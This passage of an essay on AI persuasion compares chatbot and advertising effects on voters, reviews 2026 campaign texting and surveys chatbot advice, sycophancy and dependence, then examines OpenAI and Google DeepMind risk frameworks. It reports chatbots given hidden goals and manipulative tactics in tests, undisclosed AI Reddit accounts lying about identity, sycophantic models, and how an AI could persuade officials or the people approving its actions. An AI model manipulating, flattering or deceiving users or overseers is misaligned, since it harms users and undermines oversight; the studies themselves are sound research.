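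A "persuaded voter" here means someone who newly agrees with a tuition policy, which is easier to achieve than changing a vote for president. If only one point of the effect lasted instead of five, the chatbot would cost about $240 to $370 per vote, though an advertisement would also cost more.

### Whether advertising is easier to scale

Despite the lower price, Chen and colleagues conclude that traditional methods are easier to scale. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people, which would yield 21,000 votes at 0.05 percentage points per person. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked with all of them would gain about 5,500 votes.

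Meta has a far larger audience, but few of its users accepted the invitation. The researchers estimate that if the paid version reached 130 million American adults, about half the total, it would produce 1.1 million conversations of at least two statements and 57,000 votes, more than the YouTube figure. The two methods produce similar numbers of votes per million people reached, roughly 440 for the chatbot and 500 for the advertisement.

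So the scaling argument also depends on the discount. If the advertisement kept 14% of its effect, the month on YouTube would produce 294,000 votes, and the chatbot could not produce nearly as many. The Meta estimate is probably too high in any case, because a university ran the invitations and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other sponsors.

### Reply rates in the 2026 midterms

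American campaigns tried the same thing by text message in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. The software works from material the campaign approved. It can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about.

NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that a person almost always writes and sends the opening text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. A better model may therefore improve the conversations without getting more voters to reply.

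The largest documented case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million people, targeting voters it had identified as undecided. The message introduced a virtual assistant that would answer questions about Taylor's record. Just over 10,000 people, or about 0.9%, responded. Taylor won easily, but the effect of the texts is unknown because nobody compared recipients with similar people who did not get them.

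Other figures come from companies that sell the service. CMOtech reports two vendors' claim that nearly 71,000 texts in one campaign drew a 2% response. A partner at another firm, Vector Political, told NPR that 5–10% of people respond. The partner also counted 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about one per hundred. These figures could both be true if the firm texted each person several times, or if many responses were too short to count as conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a 1.7% response rate from CBS for one midterm campaign.

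| Approach | Reported uptake |
|---|---|
| Meta invitation with $1 payment | 0.9% of people who saw it made at least two statements |
| Wisconsin Supreme Court texts | About 0.9% of recipients replied |
| Vector Political's texts | 0.8–1.2 conversations per 100 texts; 5–10% of people responding, by the firm's estimate |
| One midterm campaign | 1.7% of targeted voters responded |
| Two vendors' texting campaign | 2% response |

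Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of an August 2026 news feature in *Science* on AI persuasion, reports that Yale researchers offered Facebook users a dollar to talk politics with an AI and that only 73 of 8,000 did so. These are the rounded numbers from the Meta test by Chen and colleagues, in the first row of this table, not the results of a second trial. The people who did not take up the offer had seen an advertisement, perhaps while scrolling past it, which is different from refusing to talk.

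Even so, most of the figures lie between 1% and 2%, and they come from a university, a political group and several businesses with different reasons to report them. The much higher estimate of 5–10% comes from a firm that would benefit from a high number.

### How people judge AI outreach

Low reply rates could reflect a dislike of AI, or just of campaign texts. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that she received up to five political messages a day and could not tell who had sent them.

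Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tried to separate objections to being persuaded from objections to talking with a chatbot. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they considered highly important. They randomly varied both whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade the person and whether the contact was a human campaigner or a chatbot.

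In both countries, people found persuasive outreach less acceptable than informational outreach and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also trusted the organisation less and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. People had the same kinds of objection when the campaigner was described as an AI, whether or not the aim was to persuade.

The results for willingness to take part were weaker. Persuasive intent reduced it in Britain but not detectably in the United States, and the researchers found no consistent reduction from using an AI in either country. This only partly supports the prediction, drawn from uses and gratifications research, that people will avoid a conversation that offers only someone else's argument. Asking people whether they would take part is also a poor test of real behaviour, since agreeing to an imaginary conversation takes no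 effort and far more people may say yes than would answer a text.

The penalty may hurt the campaign's reputation more than its reply rate, and it may not weaken the arguments much either. In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that called itself human and one that called itself an AI were equally persuasive. But Hedrih notes that taking part in a scientific study may have made the AI seem more neutral than a campaign's chatbot would. North Dakota and California already require campaigns to disclose the use of a virtual assistant in the first message, so many voters will know before they decide whether to answer.

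### A million text messages

The accounting formula shows what these reply rates mean for an election. Suppose a presidential campaign texts one million voters and 1.7% of them talk with its chatbot. Suppose also that the conversations have an average effect of three points, the gap Lin and colleagues found for Harris between opposing chatbots, and that 34% of the effect lasts, as in their experiment. Three points is a generous estimate for one chatbot alone.

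The alternative is to show one advertisement to the same million voters. In surveys, Hewitt and colleagues found that advertisements for the 2020 presidential race had an average effect of 0.8 points. If the effect in real viewing is 14% as large, it is 0.11 points. I assume that it fades at the same rate as the chatbot's effect. The immigration experiment gives some support for this, since the effects of the video and the chatbot faded about equally fast.

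Chatbot: 1.7% × 3 points × 34% = 0.017 points, or 173 votes

Advertisement: 100% × 0.11 points × 34% = 0.038 points, or 381 votes

The advertisement wins by about two to one, although its effect on each person who sees it is tiny. Varying the reply rate gives the following results for the chatbot:

| Share of voters who talk with the chatbot | Votes gained per million texted |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 92 |
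| 1.7% | 173 |
| 3.7% | 377 |
| 5% | 510 |
| 10% | 1,020 |

The chatbot outperforms the advertisement when the reply rate is above about 3.7%. Most of the reported rates are lower than this, but Vector Political's estimate is higher, so a campaign would favor the chatbot if it believed the firm and the advertisement if it believed the Wisconsin figures.

The reply rate the chatbot needs to match the advertisement depends heavily on how much of the advertisement's survey effect survives among real viewers. The chatbot would need a reply rate of 0.3% if 1% of that effect survived, and 16% if 60% did. Researchers would therefore learn more from measuring how real viewers respond to advertisements than from another survey estimate of how persuasive chatbots are.

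The calculation also counts every reply as a full conversation. According to Tadepalli, only 10–20% of those who responded in the 1.7% campaign stayed engaged for an hour or more. An hour is much longer than necessary, since the American experiment used three rounds of messages, but a one-word reply is hardly a conversation. The people who chose to reply may also have been supporters who needed no persuading, opponents who wanted an argument, or undecided voters with a real question, and the reported figures do not show how many of each there were.

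Cost could reverse the ranking. At $50 per thousand views, the advertisement would cost $50,000. The texts would be better value if the whole operation cost less than about $23,000, or 2.3 cents per voter. Nearly all the money would go on reaching people, because the AI's side of 17,000 conversations would cost only $850 at five cents each.

### Attention as the bottleneck

Simon makes a similar argument. Persuasive conversations have become "dirt cheap", at least in theory, because a campaign no longer needs a person to hold each one. But voters have no more time for them than before. Simon expects this to limit good uses as well as bad ones. For example, a health service whose chatbot could persuade smokers to quit would still have to get smokers to talk with it.

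The reply rates support this view for campaigns that contact strangers. Simon adds that shifting a view someone already holds is "harder still", but the evidence supports this less well. In the policy experiments, people who began on the other side changed their views a lot once they were in a conversation. The claim fits the choice between Harris and Trump much better, because the effects there were small. For many policies, then, it seems harder to get people into a conversation than to persuade them once they are in one.

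This argument applies only to a persuader who has to interrupt people. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, points to a case where no interruption was necessary. University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit forum, and the accounts changed minds more often than about 98% of the forum's human users. OpenAI's contractors, rating the same model's written arguments on similar topics, had put it at only about the 78th percentile. People post their opinions on that forum to have them challenged, so the AI had their attention from the start. The accounts also lied about who they were, which a campaign could not safely do.

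Linch nonetheless gives more weight to the apparent lack of AI persuasion in the real world than to the experiments, and places current systems between an ordinary person and a median professional. That estimate covers much more than conversation, including building relationships and winning attention, so it does not contradict the finding that AI beats canvassers in a text chat.

### What missing effects can show

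Tadepalli goes further. If campaigns and intelligence agencies all have access to a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now, and they are not. The main evidence is as follows:

- Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost heavily.
- Polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. If AI messages had produced a late swing, Republicans should have beaten their polls.
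- Few voters replied to AI texts.
- In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

The election results are weak evidence because a party can lose heavily for many reasons, and there is no comparison group to show how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. The spending also went on video advertisements that campaigns made with AI, whereas the large laboratory effects come from conversations with AI.

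Polling errors are no better as evidence of chatbot persuasion. In the example above, texting a million voters moved them by 0.017 points. A four-point error is more than 200 times as large, so an effect of that size would be too small to detect in the polls, whichever party had used the chatbot. Even a 10% reply rate would move voters by only a tenth of a point. Persuasion that happened early would already be reflected in the polls, so it would not show up as an error. Pollsters can also miss by several points because they reach the wrong mix of people or misjudge who will vote. Democrats were also using AI texts, as Parsi's campaign and the Wisconsin group show.

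The influence operations are more informative, but the information is about how many people the posts reached. Posts that nobody reads cannot persuade anyone, however good the arguments are. The first report also covers only operations that OpenAI caught, all from 2024 or earlier. Tadepalli adds that bot accounts on social media do not seem to change anyone's mind, but this point has a similar weakness, because a reader persuaded by a fake account would probably not know that it was fake.

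The reply rate is the best evidence in the essay because it directly measures a step in the process. Together with the election results, it is evidence against the claim that a chatbot sways large parts of the electorate. But it doesn't show whether a chatbot gains no votes or a few hundred per million texts. Tadepalli has good reason to doubt that laboratory effects translate into comparable effects on elections, but "no" is too strong an answer to whether they translate at all.

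A campaign could easily run a better test by leaving a random tenth of its list without texts, surveying both groups shortly before the election, and comparing everyone it texted with everyone it did not. Comparing only those who replied would bring back the problem of self-selection. Effects this small might go undetected even with a list of a million people, but the result would at least set an upper limit on what the texts achieved.

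### Close elections, repetition and everyday use

A few hundred votes can decide a very close race. If the 173 votes in the example all came from the other candidate, the margin would change by 346. Katz made the same point about the limited effects of older media. Chatbots have no special advantage here, though, since the advertisement would have gained more votes and the opponent can send texts too.

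More people might reply if the campaign kept texting them. If each text drew replies from 1.7% of those who had not yet replied, about 5% would have replied after three texts, which is past the crossover with a single advertisement. This estimate is optimistic, because someone who ignores the first text is likely to ignore the next, and more messages may drive people away. The advertiser can also repeat the advertisement, although the Facebook experiment suggests that many repetitions may add little.

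The same people might also keep talking to the chatbot. The co-founder of Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, told Deseret News (2026) that anyone who receives a text can write back throughout the campaign. Further conversations would cost a few cents each. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and feel they have a relationship with them. If ten conversations had ten times the effect of one, the chatbot in the example would gain about 1,700 votes, easily more than the advertisement. No experiment has shown that the effects add up like this, and a voter who has already heard the case for a candidate has less to learn from hearing it again.

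Everyday chatbot use would change the calculation most, because it removes the cost of finding an audience. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025. If one in ten of the million voters asked a chatbot they already used about the race, reach would be 10% without the campaign sending any texts. But the campaign would not be giving the answers, which would depend on the developer, the sources the model drew on and the question each voter asked. An answer meant to inform voters might move them much less than three points, or towards the other candidate.

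## People who seek out a chatbot's information, advice or company

The assumption that one voter in ten might ask a chatbot about a race may be too low. In September 2026, 21% of American adults said they had used AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, or planned to, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). That is about twelve times the 1.7% reply rate in the texting example, and no campaign had to pay to contact these people. Because they start the conversation themselves, the important question is how much the answers influence them.

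### Who asks about politics

The 21% probably overstates regular use, because it includes people who asked once or only planned to ask. Only 10% had used AI, or planned to use it, to decide whom to vote for. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 American adults, 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics. About 24% used them to check something they had seen or heard, 23% to learn more about a current issue and 8% to gather material to win an argument. Most (63%) were uncomfortable letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate.

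Use elsewhere looks similar or lower. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, estimate that 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* reports a survey of 1,461 German internet users before the 2024 European elections. About 44% used generative AI, but those who did seldom used it for politics, averaging 1.6 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often).

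The people a campaign most wants to reach are less likely to ask a chatbot about politics. The Germans who used AI for politics were more interested in politics than other users, trusted the news more and followed more news sources. In the United States, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found that 9% of people undecided about their vote for Congress were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 15% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters. Similarly, campaign news in Erie County mostly reached people who had already made up their minds. Asking a question takes some effort and some idea of what to ask, whereas a television bulletin can reach someone who left the set on.

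Search engines may show AI answers to people who never decided to consult an AI. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) cites surveys in which about 10% of Americans get news from chatbots, but 60% read AI-generated summaries of search results. Surveys about chatbots therefore miss many of the people who read AI answers. Unlike a chatbot, though, a summary does not reply to objections.

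### Wrong answers about voting

In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues asked six models 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten American states. In English, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave an accurate and complete answer 89% of the time, compared with 64% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. The researchers asked each question only once and used developer interfaces for five of the six models, so voters who use the ordinary apps may see different answers.

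Across all six models, about 12% of the English answers were wrong or out of date, and another 16% were unclear or left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. In Spanish, 18% were wrong or out of date. Two answers from Meta's model gave the wrong date for election day. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so errors may be less common elsewhere. But Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. The rate therefore depends on the questions and the standard for a correct answer.

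These tests examined chatbots' answers without involving voters, so they don't show what people believe or do after reading them. Many people would struggle to catch a mistake, since only 20% of Americans in AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate. Someone who misses a registration deadline because of a wrong answer loses the chance to vote without changing any opinion, so an experiment that measures only attitudes would miss the harm.

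### What people say they get from chatbots

Uses and gratifications researchers studied talking devices before ChatGPT existed. In *Smart Speakers Require Smart Management*, Xu, Chan-Olmsted and Liu (2022) asked 991 smart speaker users to rate 57 possible reasons for using the devices, much as the Israeli survey had given people a list of needs. They related these motives to users' privacy concerns and to users' feeling that the speaker was a social being. They did not study whether the speakers changed anyone's opinions.

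Interviews show in more detail what people want from AI companions, chatbots they treat as a friend, partner or confidant. For *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 people who had used one for between four months and five years. Some used dedicated services such as Replika, others general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Herzog would have recognized many of the needs they named. People wanted emotional release, a chance to express themselves, and the sense that someone was listening. One talked through recurring worries at two in the morning, when they did not want to call a friend. Another, who is autistic and felt judged for oversharing, found it safer to tell an AI certain things. A third said that "ChatGPT was there always," whereas therapists are not there when the trouble happens.

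Radio serials could offer listeners emotional release, but a companion chatbot can also remember what a user said the day before. Eom and Renner argue that users interpret technical features, such as constant availability and memory, as qualities of a relationship. Over time, some users came to rely on the companion more, some kept it in a stable role and others drifted away from it.

Kim and Rubin would expect strong effects on such users, because they choose the medium and become deeply involved in it. The interviews cannot confirm this, because they have no comparison group and asked about satisfaction rather than changes of opinion. Eom and Renner also recruited only from Reddit forums about AI companions and required repeated use, so their sample excludes people who tried a companion once and disliked it. Klapper's old complaint applies too, since finding that users feel heard does not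 show what the chatbot has persuaded them of.

Companionship is also a small part of general chatbot use. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified about 2% of messages as concerning relationships and personal reflection. Most conversations were for practical guidance, information or writing.

### What ordinary advice changes

Economists have long been puzzled that people's spending responds only weakly to the inflation they expect. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) suspected that many people don't know how to act on their expectations. Someone who expects prices to rise could buy a car now, pay off some of a mortgage or move their savings, but may do none of these.

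In July 2026 they randomly divided about 4,000 Americans into four groups:

1. The first group learned the actual rate of past inflation.
2. The second talked with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving.
3. The third received the information and had the conversation.
4. The fourth received neither.

The inflation figures change what people expect. The researchers compare the first group with the fourth to see how the figures affect spending without advice, and the third with the second to see how they affect spending with advice. By adjusting for how much expectations moved in each comparison, the researchers can tell whether the conversation changed the link between expectations and spending.

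Participants mostly asked the AI about their household budgets, and it generally recommended cutting back. This advice changed how expectations affected both planned and actual spending. But participants remained about as uncertain about inflation as before, explained it in much the same way and understood economic concepts no better. Researchers who measured only beliefs could have concluded that the AI had little influence. Because the researchers decided who had a conversation, the result does not show how many people would seek such advice or how those people would respond to it.

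*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studied people who sought advice from an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini, which an American wealth-management platform introduced in November 2024. The platform's records connect investors' questions with their later trades. *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026), an account by Baldinger's doctoral adviser, reports that investors asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of their messages, but the assistant recommended one in 18% of its answers. When an answer recommended buying something, investors acted on it within ten trading days 36% of the time.

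Some of them would have made the same purchase anyway. Baldinger estimated the assistant's effect by comparing how investors' purchases changed after they started using it with the changes among investors who had not yet started. Index funds, which hold stock in many companies, rose by 7.6 percentage points as a share of new purchases, and the effect was still present nine months later. But people may have started using the assistant because they were already rethinking how they invested.

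A second test came in December 2025, when the platform instructed the assistant to recommend specific investments more often. It reversed the change in January. The share of answers recommending a purchase rose from 18% to 33% and then fell to 6%. Funds' share of purchases rose by eight percentage points while the instruction was in place and fell by eight afterwards. This makes it much more likely that the advice itself affected what people bought, although the change also coincided with the end of the year, when people may invest bonuses or sell shares for tax reasons.

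The influence probably helped most of these investors. Baldinger estimates that it reduced the return they lost through poor diversification by an average of 0.43 percentage points. The investors had also come for advice they could act on at once, and few people are as attached to a share as to a political party. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often voters would follow a chatbot's advice about a candidate.

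People seem to learn political facts about as well from chatbots as from searching the internet. In randomised experiments with 2,858 people, Luettgau and colleagues found that conversations with AI and self-directed internet searches increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones by similar amounts, across several issues and models. This is reassuring about knowledge, but it does not show that the two methods have the same effect on opinions. Two people can learn the same number of true facts about a tax and form different views because their sources included different facts.

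In *Users’ Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT’s Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) asked 937 Americans to get information from ChatGPT on one of six subjects, ranging from immigration to highways. People liked complex answers less, but their attitudes towards the subject became more positive after receiving them. The researchers did not control how complex the answers were, so something else about the conversations may explain this. Still, the result is a reason not to treat satisfaction as a measure of influence, as someone reading studies of gratifications might.

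Few participants did much to steer the conversation. Only 19% used any of eight techniques that ChatGPT's guidelines recommend, such as giving context or asking for step-by-step reasoning, and about 7% asked for sources. Those who used the techniques were more educated and more likely to lean Democratic.

The quality of the advice people get can depend heavily on how they word their questions. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of adults to write their own requests for financial advice, then simulated a lifetime of following the answers. The advice would move most people closer to what economic theory recommends. Prof G Media reports that in an MIT study with this design, people with low financial literacy asked vaguer questions and ended up with nearly $50,000 less wealth in the simulation. The people who most need advice may therefore be the least able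 to get good advice by asking for it.

### Asking for agreement

People who control the questions can avoid unwelcome answers without switching to another source. In the study by Xue and colleagues, some people did not ask for a balanced survey of the evidence. One wanted information to convince others "how awful artificial sweeteners are", and another asked ChatGPT, "Why do you defend illegal immigration?"

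Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, found that participants asked more one-sided questions when they used a conversational search system than when they used an ordinary search engine. Their questions became even more one-sided when the system reinforced their views. A search engine lists several sources, some of which may disagree with the user, whereas a chatbot may build its whole answer around a one-sided question.

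People who ask one-sided questions may still be open to changing their beliefs. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) found that people tend to choose search terms that reflect what they already believe, and that they change their beliefs more when they receive broader results. Like the Fox viewers whom Broockman and Kalla paid to watch CNN, people may miss opposing evidence that would have changed their views. If so, a developer could reduce how much a chatbot reinforces users' beliefs by having it answer broader questions than they ask.

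Many chatbots tell users what they want to hear, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased, but thought the challenging one was highly biased.

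This is close to the reinforcement that the limited-effects model predicts. But selective exposure is easier with a chatbot, because the user does not have to find a sympathetic newspaper. The same chatbot can agree with both a Democrat and a Republican, and each may think it neutral. The experiment also supports Gitlin's point that reinforcement is itself an effect, because people's views became stronger.

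Flattery can also affect how people treat others. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives, a flattering model made people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

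Chatbots don't agree with everything, though. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked their six models leading questions about disputed election claims, such as fraud in postal voting. The models usually refuted the false claims, and none endorsed them more than 4% of the time. Meta's model gave an ambiguous answer in 22% of cases and Google's in 18%. These were single questions, and a user who kept arguing might get a model to agree more often. The assistant Baldinger studied recommended funds to investors, most of whom had not asked about them, and their purchases changed, although Baldinger had considered the possibility that flattery would leave their behaviour unchanged.

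The subject of the conversation may explain much of the difference. A model can compare a claim about voting machines with public records, but it has only the user's account of a quarrel with a sister. Developers also train models to reject well-known election myths, and probably take less care with ordinary opinions about taxes. Reinforcement is therefore most likely on questions with no agreed answer, including much of politics.

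### Relying on one adviser

Choosing to use a chatbot could also increase its influence over people by reducing the number of other sources they use. Media dependency theory holds that a medium has more influence over people when it meets more of their needs, and a single chatbot can help with work, health and loneliness. Hearing both sides of a campaign protects voters, but that protection would weaken if one assistant replaced most of their other sources.

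The assistant would not need to be especially persuasive to shift someone's opinion. Suppose a person hears ten messages about a policy, five on each side, and each moves them one point towards its side, so the effects cancel out. If all ten messages instead come from one assistant, and seven favour the policy, the person moves four points in its favour, even though each message is as weak as before. This example assumes that the effects add up, which is untested.

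There is little evidence so far that chatbots have replaced other sources of political news. In a German survey, people who used AI for politics also used more news sources than others did, so they probably used it in addition to other news. But the survey dates from 2024, and it questioned people only once, so it cannot show whether someone who starts by checking the news against a chatbot later stops reading the news.

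Evidence on AI companions is more worrying, though it concerns friends rather than newspapers. Some of the people whom Eom and Renner interviewed confided in an AI to avoid burdening those around them. This may be a relief to both sides, but it also gives friends no chance to disagree. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation and followed them for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more.

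Even people who consult different chatbots may get the same advice. On Baldinger's platform, one Vanguard fund received 54% of the AI's recommendations, although it held only 16% of the assets in its category. Gupta suspects that the models learned this preference from an enthusiastic community on Reddit. An investor who asked a second model might well have received the same recommendation. Recommending a cheap, broad fund does little harm, but if chatbots shared a political slant, it would not cancel out as the errors of many independent advisers might. Commercial steering is another danger, since a company could sell placement in its chatbot's answers.

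Flattery and dependence would leave different traces in public opinion. In this invented example, two people rate a policy from 0 to 100, then use a chatbot for a year:

| | Person A | Person B | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| After a year with a chatbot that agrees with each | 22 | 78 | 50 | 56 |
| After a year with a chatbot that favours the policy | 40 | 80 | 60 | 40 |

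The agreeable chatbot drives the two apart without changing their average opinion, so a study that measured only shifts in public opinion would miss its effect. The slanted chatbot moves both in the same direction, which a study of polarisation would miss. A single chatbot could have both effects if it agrees with people on subjects they care about and steers them on subjects where they have no opinion.

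Current evidence fits this combination. Rathje and colleagues found that opinions on political topics became more extreme, whereas the investors Baldinger studied moved towards the same few funds. The studies are only loosely comparable, because Rathje's measured attitudes after a short conversation and Baldinger's measured purchases over months. Neither followed people's political opinions while they used a chatbot they had chosen themselves.

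No study yet covers the years over which people might come to rely on one assistant. Kalla's eight-week experiment, the longest on political persuasion so far, tested hidden arguments about a single policy, not flattery or dependence. A better test would recruit people who already use a chatbot, randomly give them an agreeable version or one that volunteers opposing evidence, and follow them for at least a year. It would need to record their opinions, which newspapers they still read, and whom they still ask for advice. It would also need to record who stops using the chatbot, because the version that volunteers opposing evidence could protect only the people who kept using it.

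## What AI developers and governments assume about users when they rate persuasion risk

AI companies and governments have to rate the danger of persuasive AI now, before anyone has followed users of one assistant for years. Their documents seldom discuss audiences directly, but any rating depends on assumptions about how many people will talk with the AI and how they will respond.

### How many people a persuader needs

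A campaign that wants to swing a national election has to change many thousands of votes, so voters who ignore its messages help protect the result. A fraud can succeed even when almost everyone ignores it. For example, if an AI messaged a million people, 1% of them replied, and 1% of those who replied did what it asked, it would have persuaded 100 people. That would change the votes of only 0.01% of the people it messaged, but if each of the 100 transferred £5,000 instead, the fraud would take £500,000.

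Self-selection can also help fraudsters. They lose almost nothing when people delete the message, and the people who answer are probably more trusting than average. The average effect in an experiment that assigns exposure may therefore understate the effect on the people who matter to fraudsters or extremist recruiters.

The average is even less useful for judging attempts to influence officials. Suppose any one of 50 officials could approve an export licence, and an AI has a 2% chance of persuading each of them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A person who approves an AI system's actions is even more vulnerable, because their job requires them to read what the system writes. How long the persuasion lasts hardly matters if one approval is enough to cause harm.

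### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI once had a persuasion category in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which dangerous abilities the company tests for before releasing a model. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the highest level in the original version, which described a model able to "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief". This standard concerns how people respond once they are exposed to the model, and it is extremely high. A chatbot that persuaded one user in a hundred to hand over their savings would fall far short of it.

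The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the persuasion category. It covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI states that persuasion does not fit these criteria but does not say which ones it fails. The most likely are severity and immediacy, since public opinion usually takes time to change and opponents can respond.

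Instead, OpenAI relies on rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). These measures limit who can use the AI to persuade and how often, so they mainly reduce reach. OpenAI also argues that many persuasion risks need a response from society as a whole, and supports standards and laws on labelling the origin of AI content. Labels help only if people notice them and become more sceptical. In the bookshop experiment described earlier, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made little difference to what people chose.

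Some targeted threats remain in the framework under other names, in research categories that OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. One category covers models that can carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed". Another covers models that undermine their own safeguards, for example through deception. In both cases, manipulating a person is a step towards some other harm, and the size of the audience is irrelevant.

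An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it seemed reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service, because the risk is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with weapons. thezvi replies that the need for a response from society does not excuse OpenAI from making its own. The researcher's point is strong for elections, since nobody can observe how many voters will consult a model before its release. It is weaker for the model's effect on the people who use it, which a company can measure by paying people to talk with the model.

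### What Google DeepMind measures before release

Google DeepMind does run such experiments. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a level for harmful manipulation, which the company calls exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. The first condition concerns how much the model affects the people exposed to it. The second also depends on how many people it reaches, unless those affected are unusually powerful. The definition gives no figure for the size of the effect or the number of people reached.

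The framework takes resistance to persuasion into account in its recommendation on security. Google DeepMind advises against very costly measures to stop the theft of a manipulative model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and partly because "social defenses" against large-scale misuse are viable. These defences presumably include opposing campaigns, journalists and friends, much as they did for Klapper. They would help much less against an AI that talks privately with one victim. The framework also treats small or private deployments as potentially less risky, which makes sense for elections but not for an attempt to influence one official.

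Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in the UK, recruited through Prolific. Some talked with a chatbot told to win them over to a position and given manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. On most measures, the chatbot changed beliefs and behaviour (willingness to sign a petition or donate) more than the flashcards did. Gemini 3 Pro was not detectably more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the company concluded that the new model had not reached the framework's threshold for manipulation.

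*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the United States and India. A third of the participants talked with a chatbot that had a hidden goal and was instructed to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked with one that also had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive them. The rest read cards that favoured the same side as the chatbots. Participants could then commit money, for example by giving up part of a bonus.

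| Subject | Moved further towards the side they leaned to | Changed sides | Agreed to a next step, such as signing a petition | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More often with AI | More often with AI | More often with AI | No clear difference |
| Finance | More often with AI | More often with AI | No clear difference | More often with AI |
| Health | Less often with the AI told not to deceive | More often with the manipulative AI | No clear difference | No clear difference |

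Because the cards were slanted too, the results show only what a chatbot adds beyond them, and the chatbot's full effect may be larger. The cards were unusually persuasive on health, which could explain some of the weak results on that topic. Participants in India also responded differently from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure, so a test on British volunteers may be a poor guide to how a model affects users worldwide.

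In the policy studies, the manipulative instructions raised the share of the chatbot's replies that contained a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make it detectably more persuasive. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt. They may have noticed the pressure and resisted it, or the chatbot may have used these appeals more on people who were already resisting. Attacks on other groups, however, were associated with more belief change.

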